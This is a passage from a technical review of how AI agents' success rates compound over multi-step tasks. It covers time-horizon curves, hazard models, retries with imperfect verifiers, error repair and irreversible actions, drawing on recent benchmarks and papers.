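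Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, tested ten coding agents on 73 software features. The agent extends each feature in 2 to 10 stages within one continuous session. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of complete features worked at the end. The product model would predict a lower figure, about 22%, if every stage had the same success rate as the first, given the number of stages in each feature.

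Runs on the longest features, those with five or more stages, succeeded less often than multiplication predicts. Only two of about 130 succeeded (1.5%), whereas five stages at 62.7% each would give 10%. But there are only 13 such features, and Wang, Wu and colleagues never measured the later stages alone, so those stages may be harder. Among runs that had passed every earlier stage, success at the next one ranged from 66.6% to 77.7%, with no downward trend, which is somewhat better than at the first stage. Either shared difficulty across a feature's stages or easier later stages would produce such a rise.

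### When a mistake spreads

In FEATUREARC, agents passed the tests of a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time if they had passed the previous stage and 22.6% if they had failed it. Part of this gap could arise because some features are hard at every stage. But the gap remains among agents working on the same stage of the same feature, at 72.6% against 29.0%. This may still be because the agents that passed the previous stage were better ones.

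Cuadron and Gupta made a cleaner comparison by taking requests that followed an undetected mistake and having the same model attempt them again from the developers' correct code. Three models failed 22% to 29% of these requests on the broken code and 6% to 14% on the correct code. Requests that follow a mistake are harder than usual, which explained about half of the original gap for Claude Fable 5, somewhat more than a third for GPT-6 Astra and none for Kimi K3. The broken code probably caused the rest, although the confidence interval for Fable 5 alone includes zero.

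Such failures make a product calculated from complete runs far too low. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 84% of all requests in its chains, including those that came after a mistake. Raising 84% to the 20th power gives 3%, but the agent's strict completion rate was 56%.

### Comparisons that do not isolate the steps

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer-use tasks in which other agents supply false or outdated information. A task has about five checks on average, and an agent passes only if it satisfies all of them. GPT-6 Astra satisfied 66.7% of the checks and passed 28.7% of the tasks, while the predicted pass rate if checks failed independently was 13.8%. All 15 models passed more tasks than predicted. However, the prediction appears to use each model's average rate for every check, so differences in difficulty between tasks are enough to create a gap.

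Lai and colleagues also report a "co-failure lift", which measures how much more likely than chance a second check is to fail once one has failed. A lift of 1 means the failures are independent. On easy tasks, the lift was significantly above 1 for 11 of the 15 models and reached 2.26 for Kimi K3. On hard tasks, it was between 0.99 and 1.06. They conclude that one early mistake tends to ruin a short task, while long tasks accumulate unrelated mistakes.

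This result may not be about length. The main text defines easy and hard tasks by the length of the reference solution, but the appendix defines them by how well the other models did, and the numbers fit the appendix's definition better. GPT-5.6 Sol has a lift of 1.42 over all tasks, but only 1.09, 1.00 and 1.03 within the easy, middle and hard groups. The lift can fall this much only if failure rates differ widely between the groups. Sol's average scores on short, medium and long tasks were 67%, 67% and 52%, which differ far too little. Much of the correlation probably came from some tasks being harder than others, and sorting the tasks by difficulty removed it.

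Khanal and colleagues found that some models did worse on longer tasks than multiplying success rates would predict. They tested ten open models in 23,392 runs on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need. Average success was 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% up to half an hour, 50.5% up to two hours and 52.1% beyond that. They predicted each model's success rate on medium tasks by squaring its rate on short ones, and on long tasks by raising that short-task rate to the fourth power. Mistral Nemo completed 12.1% of medium tasks, against a predicted 28.6%, and Qwen3 30B completed 22.2% of long tasks, against a predicted 33.0%. They attribute such shortfalls to positively correlated errors, but at fixed success rates such correlation cannot cause a shortfall.

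Applying the same rule to all ten models changes the result. Six did worse than predicted on medium tasks, but eight did better than predicted on long ones, where success averaged 50.5% against a predicted 46%.

The rule does not test the product model, because the long tasks are not chains of the short ones. Human time is also a poor guide to the number of steps. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks of 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent only 4 to 8 tool calls, while equally long software tasks take 15 to 25. They also report that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% on the longest. A simpler explanation than the one they give, correlation between steps, is that the longest tasks are harder from the start, since no earlier subtask can have caused a failure at the first one.

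### What the designs have in common

The table compares the results with the predictions for independent failures. For Cuadron and Gupta, FEATUREARC, and Khanal and colleagues, each prediction is the published average rate raised to the appropriate power.

| Measurement | Steps measured alone | Requirement for success | Independent prediction | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, 20 subtasks | Yes, for each model and world | Final subtask and some earlier steps | 41.4% | 74.4% |
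| Cuadron and Gupta, 20 requests | Yes, averaged over projects | Every request, with nothing broken later | 33% | just under 40% |
| FEATUREARC, 2 to 10 stages | First stage only | Whole feature works at the end | 22% | 28.5% |
| Lai and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | No, checks within one task | Every required check | 13.8% | 28.7% |
| Khanal and colleagues, long tasks | No, different tasks | Whole task | 46% | 50.5% |

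Actual success is higher than predicted in every row, as the association theorem would suggest. But pooling easy and hard tasks also tends to produce this gap, and four of the five predictions use pooled rates. The exception is the prediction for Wan and colleagues' chains, which do not require every step.

Keeping one conversation throughout a chain may also make an agent's successes cluster, because an agent that understands a simulated API early on can use that knowledge in later steps. BOBA's agents start a new conversation for every request, which removes this source of correlation and leaves only what the code carries forward. Researchers could measure the effect by running the same chains with and without a shared conversation and grading every step.

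For the composite curve, the coding chains are the better guide to tasks in which every step counts. They succeed more often than the product of their steps' success rates predicts, as if 20 requests were about 17 independent ones. This would move the point of 50% success earlier by about 0.2 units of log-odds, or one month if each subskill takes two years to go from 10% to 90%. The widths would be 0.12 in p and 3.15 in log-odds, close to the baseline of 0.10 and 3.14. Wan and colleagues' chains behave like seven independent steps, which would move the same point about six months earlier. Their result suggests that a task with 20 nominal parts may require success on far fewer of them.

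## How the failure rate changes on longer tasks

Most tasks have no agreed list of steps, so nobody can multiply the steps' success rates. But tasks can be compared by how long they take a person, and longer tasks presumably contain more steps. METR, a research nonprofit, rates AI agents by their time horizon, the task length in human working time at which an agent succeeds half the time. If the steps' success rates multiply, success should fall with task length along a particular curve.

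### Task length in human time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays specialists, mostly in software, to attempt each task, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. The agent makes six attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length, and the horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%. The agent's own working time, usually several times shorter than a person's, is not counted.

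The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. By May 2026 the tasks were too short to measure the best agents well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks, estimates a horizon of about one human work week for models such as GPT-6 Astra, and finds that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

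The trend in time horizons is more robust than the estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, treating human completion times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

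### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as measured in human time. To see why this is the product model, suppose a task contains c steps per minute and each step fails independently with probability ε. A task of t minutes then has ct steps, and its success rate is

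S(t) = (1−ε)^(ct) = 2^(−t/T),

where T is the 50% horizon. Task length has taken the place of the number of steps, and T works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. Nobody has to say what the steps are or how many there are.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. It implies that the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times out of five, is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported a ratio of roughly 0.2 across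 models, which is further from 0.32.

The constant-hazard curve fitted people's results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%.

### A hazard that appears to fall

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last. It adds a shape parameter k:

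S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

The hazard is the rate at which an agent fails at a given point in a task, if it hasn't failed already. It stays constant when the Weibull shape parameter k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. In February, Ord gave up his earlier hypothesis of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He estimates that k is about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the hazard falls by 24% each time the length of task completed doubles.

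The next table compares agents with the same 50% horizon but differently shaped curves. The last column uses METR's own curve, the log-logistic. Its slope is about 0.6 log-odds per doubling of task length, the average reported in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 (agents) | Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) | Log-logistic |
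|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% | 88% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% | 23% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 12% |

A falling hazard therefore gives higher success rates on very long tasks, and lower ones on short tasks, than a constant hazard would. The size of the effect depends on k, and estimates of k are loose. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9. At 0.9, the success rate at four times the horizon is 9%, close to the 6% under a constant hazard.

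As models improved, the hazard fell at all task lengths together, and the shape of its curve hardly changed. On a Weibull curve with a fixed k, dividing the hazard by the same factor at every moment lengthens all horizons in the same proportion. This fits the original data, in which the 50% and 80% horizons doubled every 212 and 213 days. The web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) equates the factor by which the hazard falls with the factor by which horizons grow, so that halving the hazard would double every horizon. That holds only if the hazard is constant. At k = 0.6, halving the hazard makes every horizon about 3.2 times as long.

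Suppose the hazard really falls this way within each task. Divide a task into 20 equal segments and let p be the chance of getting through the first one. The whole task's success rate is then p^(20^0.6), or about p^6, so the 20 segments reduce it only as much as about six independent subskills would. For the whole task's success rate to rise from 10% to 90%, p must rise by 0.30, or 3.27 in log-odds, compared with 0.10 and 3.14 under the product model. If the first segment's success rate takes two years to go from 10% to 90%, the whole task's reaches 50% about seven months earlier than under the product model.

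### How a constant hazard can look like a falling one

METR assigns each task one length and records each run as a success or failure, so it doesn't measure an agent's hazard partway through a task. The falling hazard is inferred by comparing short tasks with different, longer ones.

Recovery within a task would produce the pattern. An agent that gets through the first few hours may by then understand the code or have repaired its early mistakes. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce it, even without recovery. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a constant 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a constant 50% chance.

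| Hours | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent chance of failing in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 24% |
| 2 | 81% | 25% | 53% | 19% |
| 4 | 66% | 6% | 36% | 13% |
| 8 | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 10% |

The apparent hazard drops by two thirds because nearly all the successes on eight-hour tasks come from the easy group. A Weibull curve drawn through the one-hour and eight-hour results has k = 0.70, well within Hamilton's range. This explanation is the shared-factor model from earlier, with difficulty as the shared factor. Ord himself raised the possibility in a 2025 footnote.

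All the models attempted the same tasks, so one mixture of easy and hard tasks would lower every estimate of k at once. This weakens the argument that changed Ord's mind, which was that every model had a k significantly below 1. The human estimate also pools people of different ability, as Ord noticed, so the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 may be weak evidence that people are better at recovering from errors.

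There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had a 50% success rate, six attempts at it would all have the same outcome only 3% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that, across 26 models and 228 tasks, a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If each run succeeded independently with the probability given by the model's success curve, the figure would be about 60%.

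A task's length may also be a poor measure of how many hard steps it has, since a day of programming can include hours of routine typing. If a task ten times as long has only four times as many steps that could go wrong, and each fails at a constant rate, success follows a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, since 10^0.6 is about 4. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs again. Extra minutes in that range add almost no risk of failure, which is inconsistent with a fixed number of hard steps per minute. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

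### Running the same task twice

Zhao proves that the horizon curve alone cannot show whether the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises within individual tasks. Within a broad family of models, a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 can arise from tasks with any shape of 0.6 or more, including those with a constant failure rate (a shape of 1) or a rising one (a shape above 1).

Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether the hazard within each task is constant, falling or rising. In the mixture above, two attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed in (0.9² + 0.5²)/2 = 53% of cases, the same as the success rate of a single attempt at a two-hour task. The two rates are equal whenever the hazard within each task is constant, because two one-hour attempts then carry the same total risk as one two-hour attempt. Suppose instead that all tasks are equally hard, and that the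 success rates of 70% at one hour and 53% at two hours reflect a hazard that declines during each task. Two attempts at a one-hour task then both succeed in 0.7² = 49% of cases, less than the 53% for one attempt at two hours. If the hazard rises, two successes at one hour are more likely than one success at two hours.

Zhao applied this test to METR's two public sets of runs and found no model for which the evidence pointed to a falling hazard. In the older set, the five best models all showed a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only attempts launched at different times, which avoids shared technical faults. The results from the newer set are less clear. Three of the five models that allow the same comparison showed a rising hazard, but none of the ten best models did when Zhao kept only tasks whose length came from timing people.

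The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Neither assumption can be checked from the data. If difficulty grows faster than the time humans need, the hazard will seem to rise even though nothing gets worse during a run. Zhao recommends running agents on the same task cut off at several lengths. The coding chains described earlier come close to this, and their hazard rates were steady or rose slightly.

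The shape of METR's curve is not evidence that agents recover from errors within a task, though they may well do so. A hazard that is constant within each task but differs greatly between tasks explains both the falling curve and why repeated attempts at the same task so often have the same result.

### The 99% horizon

The choice of curve matters far more for work that must almost always succeed. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 99% horizon is 35 minutes under a constant hazard, 12 minutes on the log-logistic curve with METR's average slope, and 2 minutes on the Weibull curve with k = 0.6. These horizons differ because the failure rate falls at different speeds as tasks get shorter. Making a very short task ten times shorter divides the failure rate by 10 under a constant hazard, by about 7 on the log-logistic curve and by 4 on the Weibull curve.

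Ord reports a larger disagreement, with the Weibull's 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. The typical parameters used here give a factor of about six, but raising the log-logistic slope from 0.6 to 0.78 per doubling would make it twenty. The log-logistic fits slightly better overall, but Ord leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori. He concludes that the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain.

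Neither curve is very reliable that far out. With k = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, people would have a 99% horizon of 0.06 seconds, which is absurd. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred at every length is impossible because its grader is faulty, no agent can average above 99%.

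### One task and the average task

Time horizons can also be used to estimate how long the composite success rate takes to rise from 10% to 90% on a task of fixed length. Under a constant hazard, success is 10% when the task is 3.32 times as long as the horizon, and 90% when it is 0.152 times as long. The horizon therefore has to grow by a factor of 21.85, the same number that set the limiting width of the product model. That is 4.4 doublings, or about 16 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. With k = 0.6, the rise takes 7.4 doublings, or about 27 months, and the log-logistic curve gives almost the same figure.

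These longer times describe the average over many tasks of one length. If that average mixes easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, the success rate on any single task still rises from 10% to 90% in about 16 months. The average takes longer because success rates rise early on easy tasks and late on hard ones. If the hazard increases during each task, the rise on a single task is faster. With k = 2, close to the middle of Zhao's estimates for the best models in the newer data, it would take about 8 months, provided that progress lowers the hazard of every task by the same factor.

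Success on a particular task can therefore rise abruptly even when the benchmark average rises gradually. A forecaster who has only the average would expect too slow a rise on that task, and would not know when it begins, because that depends on how hard the task is for its length.

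## Error detection and retry: what they do to the curve

The product model gives each subskill one attempt and treats every error as final. Agents often get a second chance. A coding agent whose patch fails the tests can read the error message and write another patch. What such retries do to the composite curve depends largely on the verifier, which is any check that accepts or rejects an attempt, such as a test suite, a second model or the agent itself. (An agent without a verifier can still take a majority vote among several attempts, but voting follows different mathematics.)

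### Retries with a perfect check

Suppose the verifier is never wrong and the agent may make up to r independent attempts at each step. A step then fails only if all r attempts fail, so the success rate of an n-step task is

P = [1 − (1−p)^r]^n.

Ding and Wang give the same formula. With p = 0.9, three attempts per step raise success on the 20-subskill task from 12% to 98%. Three attempts at the whole task would raise it only to 32%, because an error at any step would still make that attempt fail.

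| Attempts allowed | p at 10% composite success | p at 50% | p at 90% | 10–90 width in p | Log-odds of p at 50% | 10–90 width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step | 0.891 | 0.966 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 3.34 | 3.14 |
| 2 per step | 0.670 | 0.815 | 0.928 | 0.26 | 1.49 | 1.84 |
| 3 per step | 0.523 | 0.676 | 0.826 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 1.47 |
| 10 per step | 0.199 | 0.287 | 0.408 | 0.21 | −0.91 | 1.02 |
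| 60 in total, for any step | 0.252 | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.15 | −0.73 | 0.71 |

Allowing three attempts per step triples the width of the curve's rise in p but cuts its width in log-odds by more than half. The curve is gentler in p because the rise now happens at intermediate values of p, where a given gain in log-odds produces a larger change in p. It is steeper in log-odds because each improvement applies to all three attempts. If a single attempt becomes ten times less likely to fail, the chance that all three fail becomes a thousand times smaller.

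Suppose again that each subskill takes two years to go from 10% to 90%, with steady progress in log-odds. With three attempts per step and a perfect check, the task makes the same rise in about 8 months, compared with 17 without retries. It reaches 50% about 4 months after the subskills do, instead of 18. Under these assumptions, error correction makes the task's rise more sudden as well as earlier.

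With a fixed number of attempts per step, the success rate still falls exponentially with task length, but more slowly. At p = 0.9, an agent has an even chance of completing about 7 steps with one attempt per step, and about 690 steps with three.

### The cost of retrying

With a perfect check and unlimited retries, the agent is certain to succeed eventually at any p above zero. Each step takes 1/p attempts on average, so n steps take n/p. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also counts the work of checking. If a check takes c times as much work as an attempt, the expected total is n(1+c)/p, measured in units of one attempt.

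Checking each step and retrying it if it fails takes far fewer attempts than repeating the whole task until a run succeeds. At p = 0.9, the 20-subskill task takes about 22 attempts with step-by-step checks. If only the final result can be checked, it takes about 8 complete runs, or 165 attempts. At p = 0.5, it takes 40 attempts with step-by-step checks and about a million complete runs, or 21 million attempts, without them.

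An agent can also check every k steps and go back to the last accepted state whenever a check fails. Zhao and colleagues show that the expected work, measured in attempts, is (n/k)(k+c)/p^k, where c is the work of one check. At p = 0.9, if a check takes as much work as an attempt, the 20-subskill task takes the equivalent of 44 attempts when the agent checks every step, 37 when it checks every second step and 173 when it checks only at the end. When errors are rare and checks don't take too much work, the most efficient interval is close to the square root of c/(1−p).

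In one test, GPT-6 Astra worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps, getting each step wrong about 5% of the time. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains came out right, close to the 45% that the product model predicts. With a check every four steps, 99 of another 100 chains came out right, but each took about 25 steps' work instead of 16. The check was a program that could calculate the correct result itself, which few real tasks have.

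Counting attempts may also understate how many tokens a difficult step uses. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), a study of how to divide a limited number of attempts among many problems, reports that wrong answers were longer than right ones in every workload, and that problems with low success rates produced longer outputs. It therefore finds that concentrating attempts on solvable problems also saves tokens. That helps with a batch of separate problems, but in a chain where every step must succeed, abandoning one step fails the whole task.

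Real agents have a limited budget for the whole task. Ding and Wang argue that if B retries have to cover k steps, each step gets about B/k of them, so longer tasks are harder both because they have more steps and because each step gets fewer retries. This assumes an equal split, which is wasteful because a step that succeeds at once leaves its spare attempts unused. With p = 0.5 and three attempts reserved for each of 20 steps, the agent completes 7% of tasks. If it can use the same 60 attempts wherever it needs them, it completes 99.7%.

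When steps share a budget of attempts, the success rate drops sharply as the number of steps exceeds the number of successes the budget is likely to produce. At p = 0.5, 60 attempts produce about 30 successes, so the agent completes 55% of 30-step tasks but fewer than 1% of 40-step tasks. On a task of fixed length, the success rate also rises sharply as p improves, going from 10% to 90% in under four months for the 20-subskill task. But if the budget grows in proportion to task length and stays comfortably above n/p, the expected number of attempts needed, the success rate approaches 100% on long tasks instead of declining exponentially.

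### Checks that accept wrong answers

Most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose one accepts right answers at a rate a and wrong answers at a rate f, the false acceptance rate, and the agent keeps trying until the verifier accepts something. Each attempt is right and accepted with probability p·a, and wrong and accepted with probability (1−p)·f. After any other outcome the agent tries again. The odds that an accepted answer is right are therefore

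p·a / [(1−p)·f] = [p/(1−p)] · (a/f).

The verifier multiplies the odds of success by a/f, whatever p is. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) makes this result the basis of a general theory of how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. The verifier adds ln(a/f) to the log-odds of every step, so the composite curve shifts left by that amount and keeps its shape. Its width stays at 3.14.

With a = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of 19, which shifts the curve by 2.94 in log-odds, or about 16 months at the assumed pace. The 20-subskill task then reaches 50% success at p = 0.60 instead of 0.966. Its success rate climbs from 10% to 90% as p goes from 0.30 to 0.91. That width of 0.61 is not much sharper than the 0.80 of a single skill.

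More attempts cannot raise a step's success rate above the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) explains that unlimited resampling brings accuracy to this limit, but with too few attempts it stays lower. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the exact success rate for N attempts as the precision multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of them. At p = 0.60 with the same verifier, the 20-subskill task succeeds 12% of the time with three attempts per step, 40% with five and 50% with ten.

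For the curve to shift without changing width, a/f must also stay the same as the agent improves. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar found that wrong answers from more capable models were more likely to pass the tests. If f doubled while composite success rose from 10% to 90%, the width would grow by ln 2, from 3.14 to 3.83.

Differences in difficulty weaken the verifier too. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a mix of easy and hard tasks checked by the same verifier. Suppose an agent working through a chain of steps succeeds 95% of the time on half of all steps and 25% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. Retrying until acceptance raises these rates to 99.7% and 86%. The new average is 93%, not the 96.6% that the odds law predicts for p = 0.60, and the agent completes 24% of 20-step tasks with a random mix of steps, not 50%. The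 odds law holds for each kind of step separately, but it fails for the average because the agent keeps retrying the hard steps, where a larger share of what the verifier accepts is wrong.

Adding a second verifier would double the shift if the two made independent mistakes. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates the effect of correlated mistakes. Suppose half of all answers are right, and each check accepts every right answer and catches 70% of errors. Five independent checks would raise accuracy to 99.8%. If the checks' verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.3, accuracy reaches only 95.3%, because errors that pass the first check are more likely to pass the others.

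If 10% of the agent's errors fool every available check, no number of checks can multiply the odds by more than ten, which limits the shift to 2.30, or about 13 months. Checks also reject some right answers, and Han shows that adding more checks can eventually lower accuracy if hardly any right answers pass reliably while some errors do. Wang and colleagues therefore advise measuring how often a second check catches the errors that the first one missed, because the second check's overall accuracy can be misleading.

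### Steps that fail every time

Retrying helps only if another attempt has a real chance of success. Suppose each step independently has a 2% chance of being one that the agent fails however often it tries, perhaps because it lacks a piece of knowledge. Even with perfect error detection and unlimited retries, the agent completes at most 0.98^20, or 67%, of 20-step tasks and 13% of 100-step tasks.

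The ceiling therefore follows the product model, with the same widths but with the share of fixable steps in place of p. The single-attempt success rate p does not determine this share, so two agents with the same p can gain very different amounts from retries.

Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, which succeeded on an average of 27% of its attempts at a set of mathematics problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. The measured success rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With many more attempts, however, it found a correct answer to 98%. Most of the 44 were therefore solvable, but unlikely to be solved in ten attempts, so whether retries can fix a failure depends partly on how many are allowed.

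Newer models still make more errors on some steps than on others. In Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic chains, GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from step to step, so a retry at a difficult step was less likely to succeed than the model's average error rate would imply.

Retries can also do badly because a failed attempt influences the next one. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, suggests that errors left in an agent's context mislead it. The main evidence comes from Verdent, a coding agent that fixed 76.1% of a set of real software issues in one attempt and 81.2% in up to three consecutive attempts. Three independent attempts, each with a 76.1% success rate, would have fixed 98.6%. Yang fits these results with a success rate that drops to 11.3% per attempt after the first failure.

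The fit is almost exact because Yang chose two success rates to match two numbers. A model in which earlier errors have no influence on later attempts fits equally well if 19% of the issues are beyond the agent and each attempt at the rest succeeds 94% of the time. Yang also reports results for USEagent, another coding agent, which started each attempt afresh. It solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% in five, whereas five independent attempts would have solved 86.7%. Earlier errors in the context cannot explain that gap, which Yang attributes to differences in task difficulty.

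Sinha and colleagues found that planted errors lower later accuracy, so clearing the context before a retry is still a sensible precaution. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to retry the same failed tasks with and without the old attempt in the context.

### Errors found later in a run

An agent may notice an error only several steps after making it. Wang and colleagues model this with three states. A run is clean if it contains no error, contaminated if it contains an error the agent could still repair, and failed once the damage is permanent. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability g, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

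A contaminated run eventually leaves that state through repair or failure, and the chance that it leaves through failure is b/(b+g). This is the share of escaped errors, the ones that the agent never catches and repairs and that therefore spoil the task. When errors are rare, the long-run hazard rate is roughly the error rate times the share that escape:

h ≈ q · b/(b+g).

The exact value of h is the smaller solution of h² − (q+g+b)h + qb = 0. The table uses Wang and colleagues' illustrative values of q = 0.03 and b = 0.05.

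| Chance of repair at each step (g) | Errors that escape | Long-run hazard per step | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.0% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 1.3% | 31% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 33% | 0.9% | 44% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 0.5% | 64% | 58% |
| 0.50 | 9% | 0.3% | 77% | 73% |

If the task needs a correct final result, the last column is the success rate. With a repair chance of 0.25, success after 100 steps is about twelve times as likely as it is without repair. But the decline is still exponential, and after 200 steps the share of clean runs has dropped from 58% to 37%.

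A constant hazard rate is therefore compatible with a great deal of repair, so the steady rates in BOBA's coding chains do not show that agents never correct themselves. Repair makes the clean share fall more slowly after the first steps, once early errors have had time to be repaired. With g = 0.25, this slowdown is complete within about ten steps, so it could not produce a hazard that keeps falling across the whole range of METR's task lengths.

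The effect on the composite curve depends on whether agents get better at repair as they get better at the steps. If an agent repairs five out of six errors whatever its p, each step spoils the task with probability (1−p)/6, and the 20-subskill task reaches 50% success at p = 0.80. The curve's widths are 0.62 in p and 4.06 in log-odds, so it rises more gradually on both axes than under the product model. On much longer tasks, where p has to be close to 1, the same repair rate mostly shifts the curve left by ln 6 in log-odds. If instead the chance of repairing an error equals p, the result is the same as with two attempts per step, and the width in log-odds shrinks to 1.84.

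An agent can also damage correct work while trying to fix it. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, adds false alarms to the calculation. For example, suppose that checking repairs 60% of errors but spoils 1% of correct steps. A step's success rate then changes from p to

0.99p + 0.6(1−p).

The check helps when p is below 0.984 and hurts when p is above it. An agent that would complete 90% of 20-step tasks without the check completes only 78% with it, and even an agent that made no errors of its own would complete only 82% with it. A check that helps a weak agent may therefore need to be made more accurate or removed as the agent improves.

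### Actions that cannot be undone

All these calculations assume that the agent can still try again after a failed attempt. An agent can restore an old version of a file, but it can't unsend an email. It also may not know whether an action has failed. If it sends a payment and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, a retry may pay twice.

When ordinary software retries a request, it avoids repeating the action by attaching a unique key, so that the receiving system can recognize a repeat. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model writes its request anew each time, so a key derived from the second version may not match the first key. Restoring an agent to a saved state can cause the same problem, because it may repeat an action that has already taken effect.

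Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often actions are duplicated by mistake. In LIMBO, leading models duplicated an action still in progress, or a request that had arrived twice, in 56% to 74% of episodes. Putting a key on every such action cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action's effects in 53% of trials.

Even a few irreversible steps can remove much of the benefit of retries. Suppose that 18 of the 20 steps allow three attempts with a perfect check and the other two allow only one. The task then reaches 50% success at p = 0.78, compared with 0.68 if the agent could retry every step, and its width increases from 0.30 to 0.36 in p and from 1.47 to 2.56 in log-odds. The delay is largest at the top of the curve, where success reaches 90% only at p = 0.95, seven or eight months later than with retries everywhere.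 By then, the two irreversible steps cause nearly all the remaining failures.

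## How well AI agents catch and repair their errors

Retries and repairs help only if something shows that a step has gone wrong. By then the error may already have caused others. Researchers have therefore studied how errors affect later steps and how often agents correct those errors.

### Errors that stay in the history

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a plan separately from how well they make one. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one or more words and had to look up their values, add them to a running sum and report the result. The model therefore needed no plan or knowledge of its own. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning,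 had made an error in more than half of its runs.

To test whether a model's earlier errors contributed to later ones, the researchers replaced its past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. This happened even in very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history, so the length of the history alone did not explain their drop in accuracy.

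Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, were not affected. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text in front of them, or that the models may work out each turn afresh because they no longer have access to their earlier reasoning.

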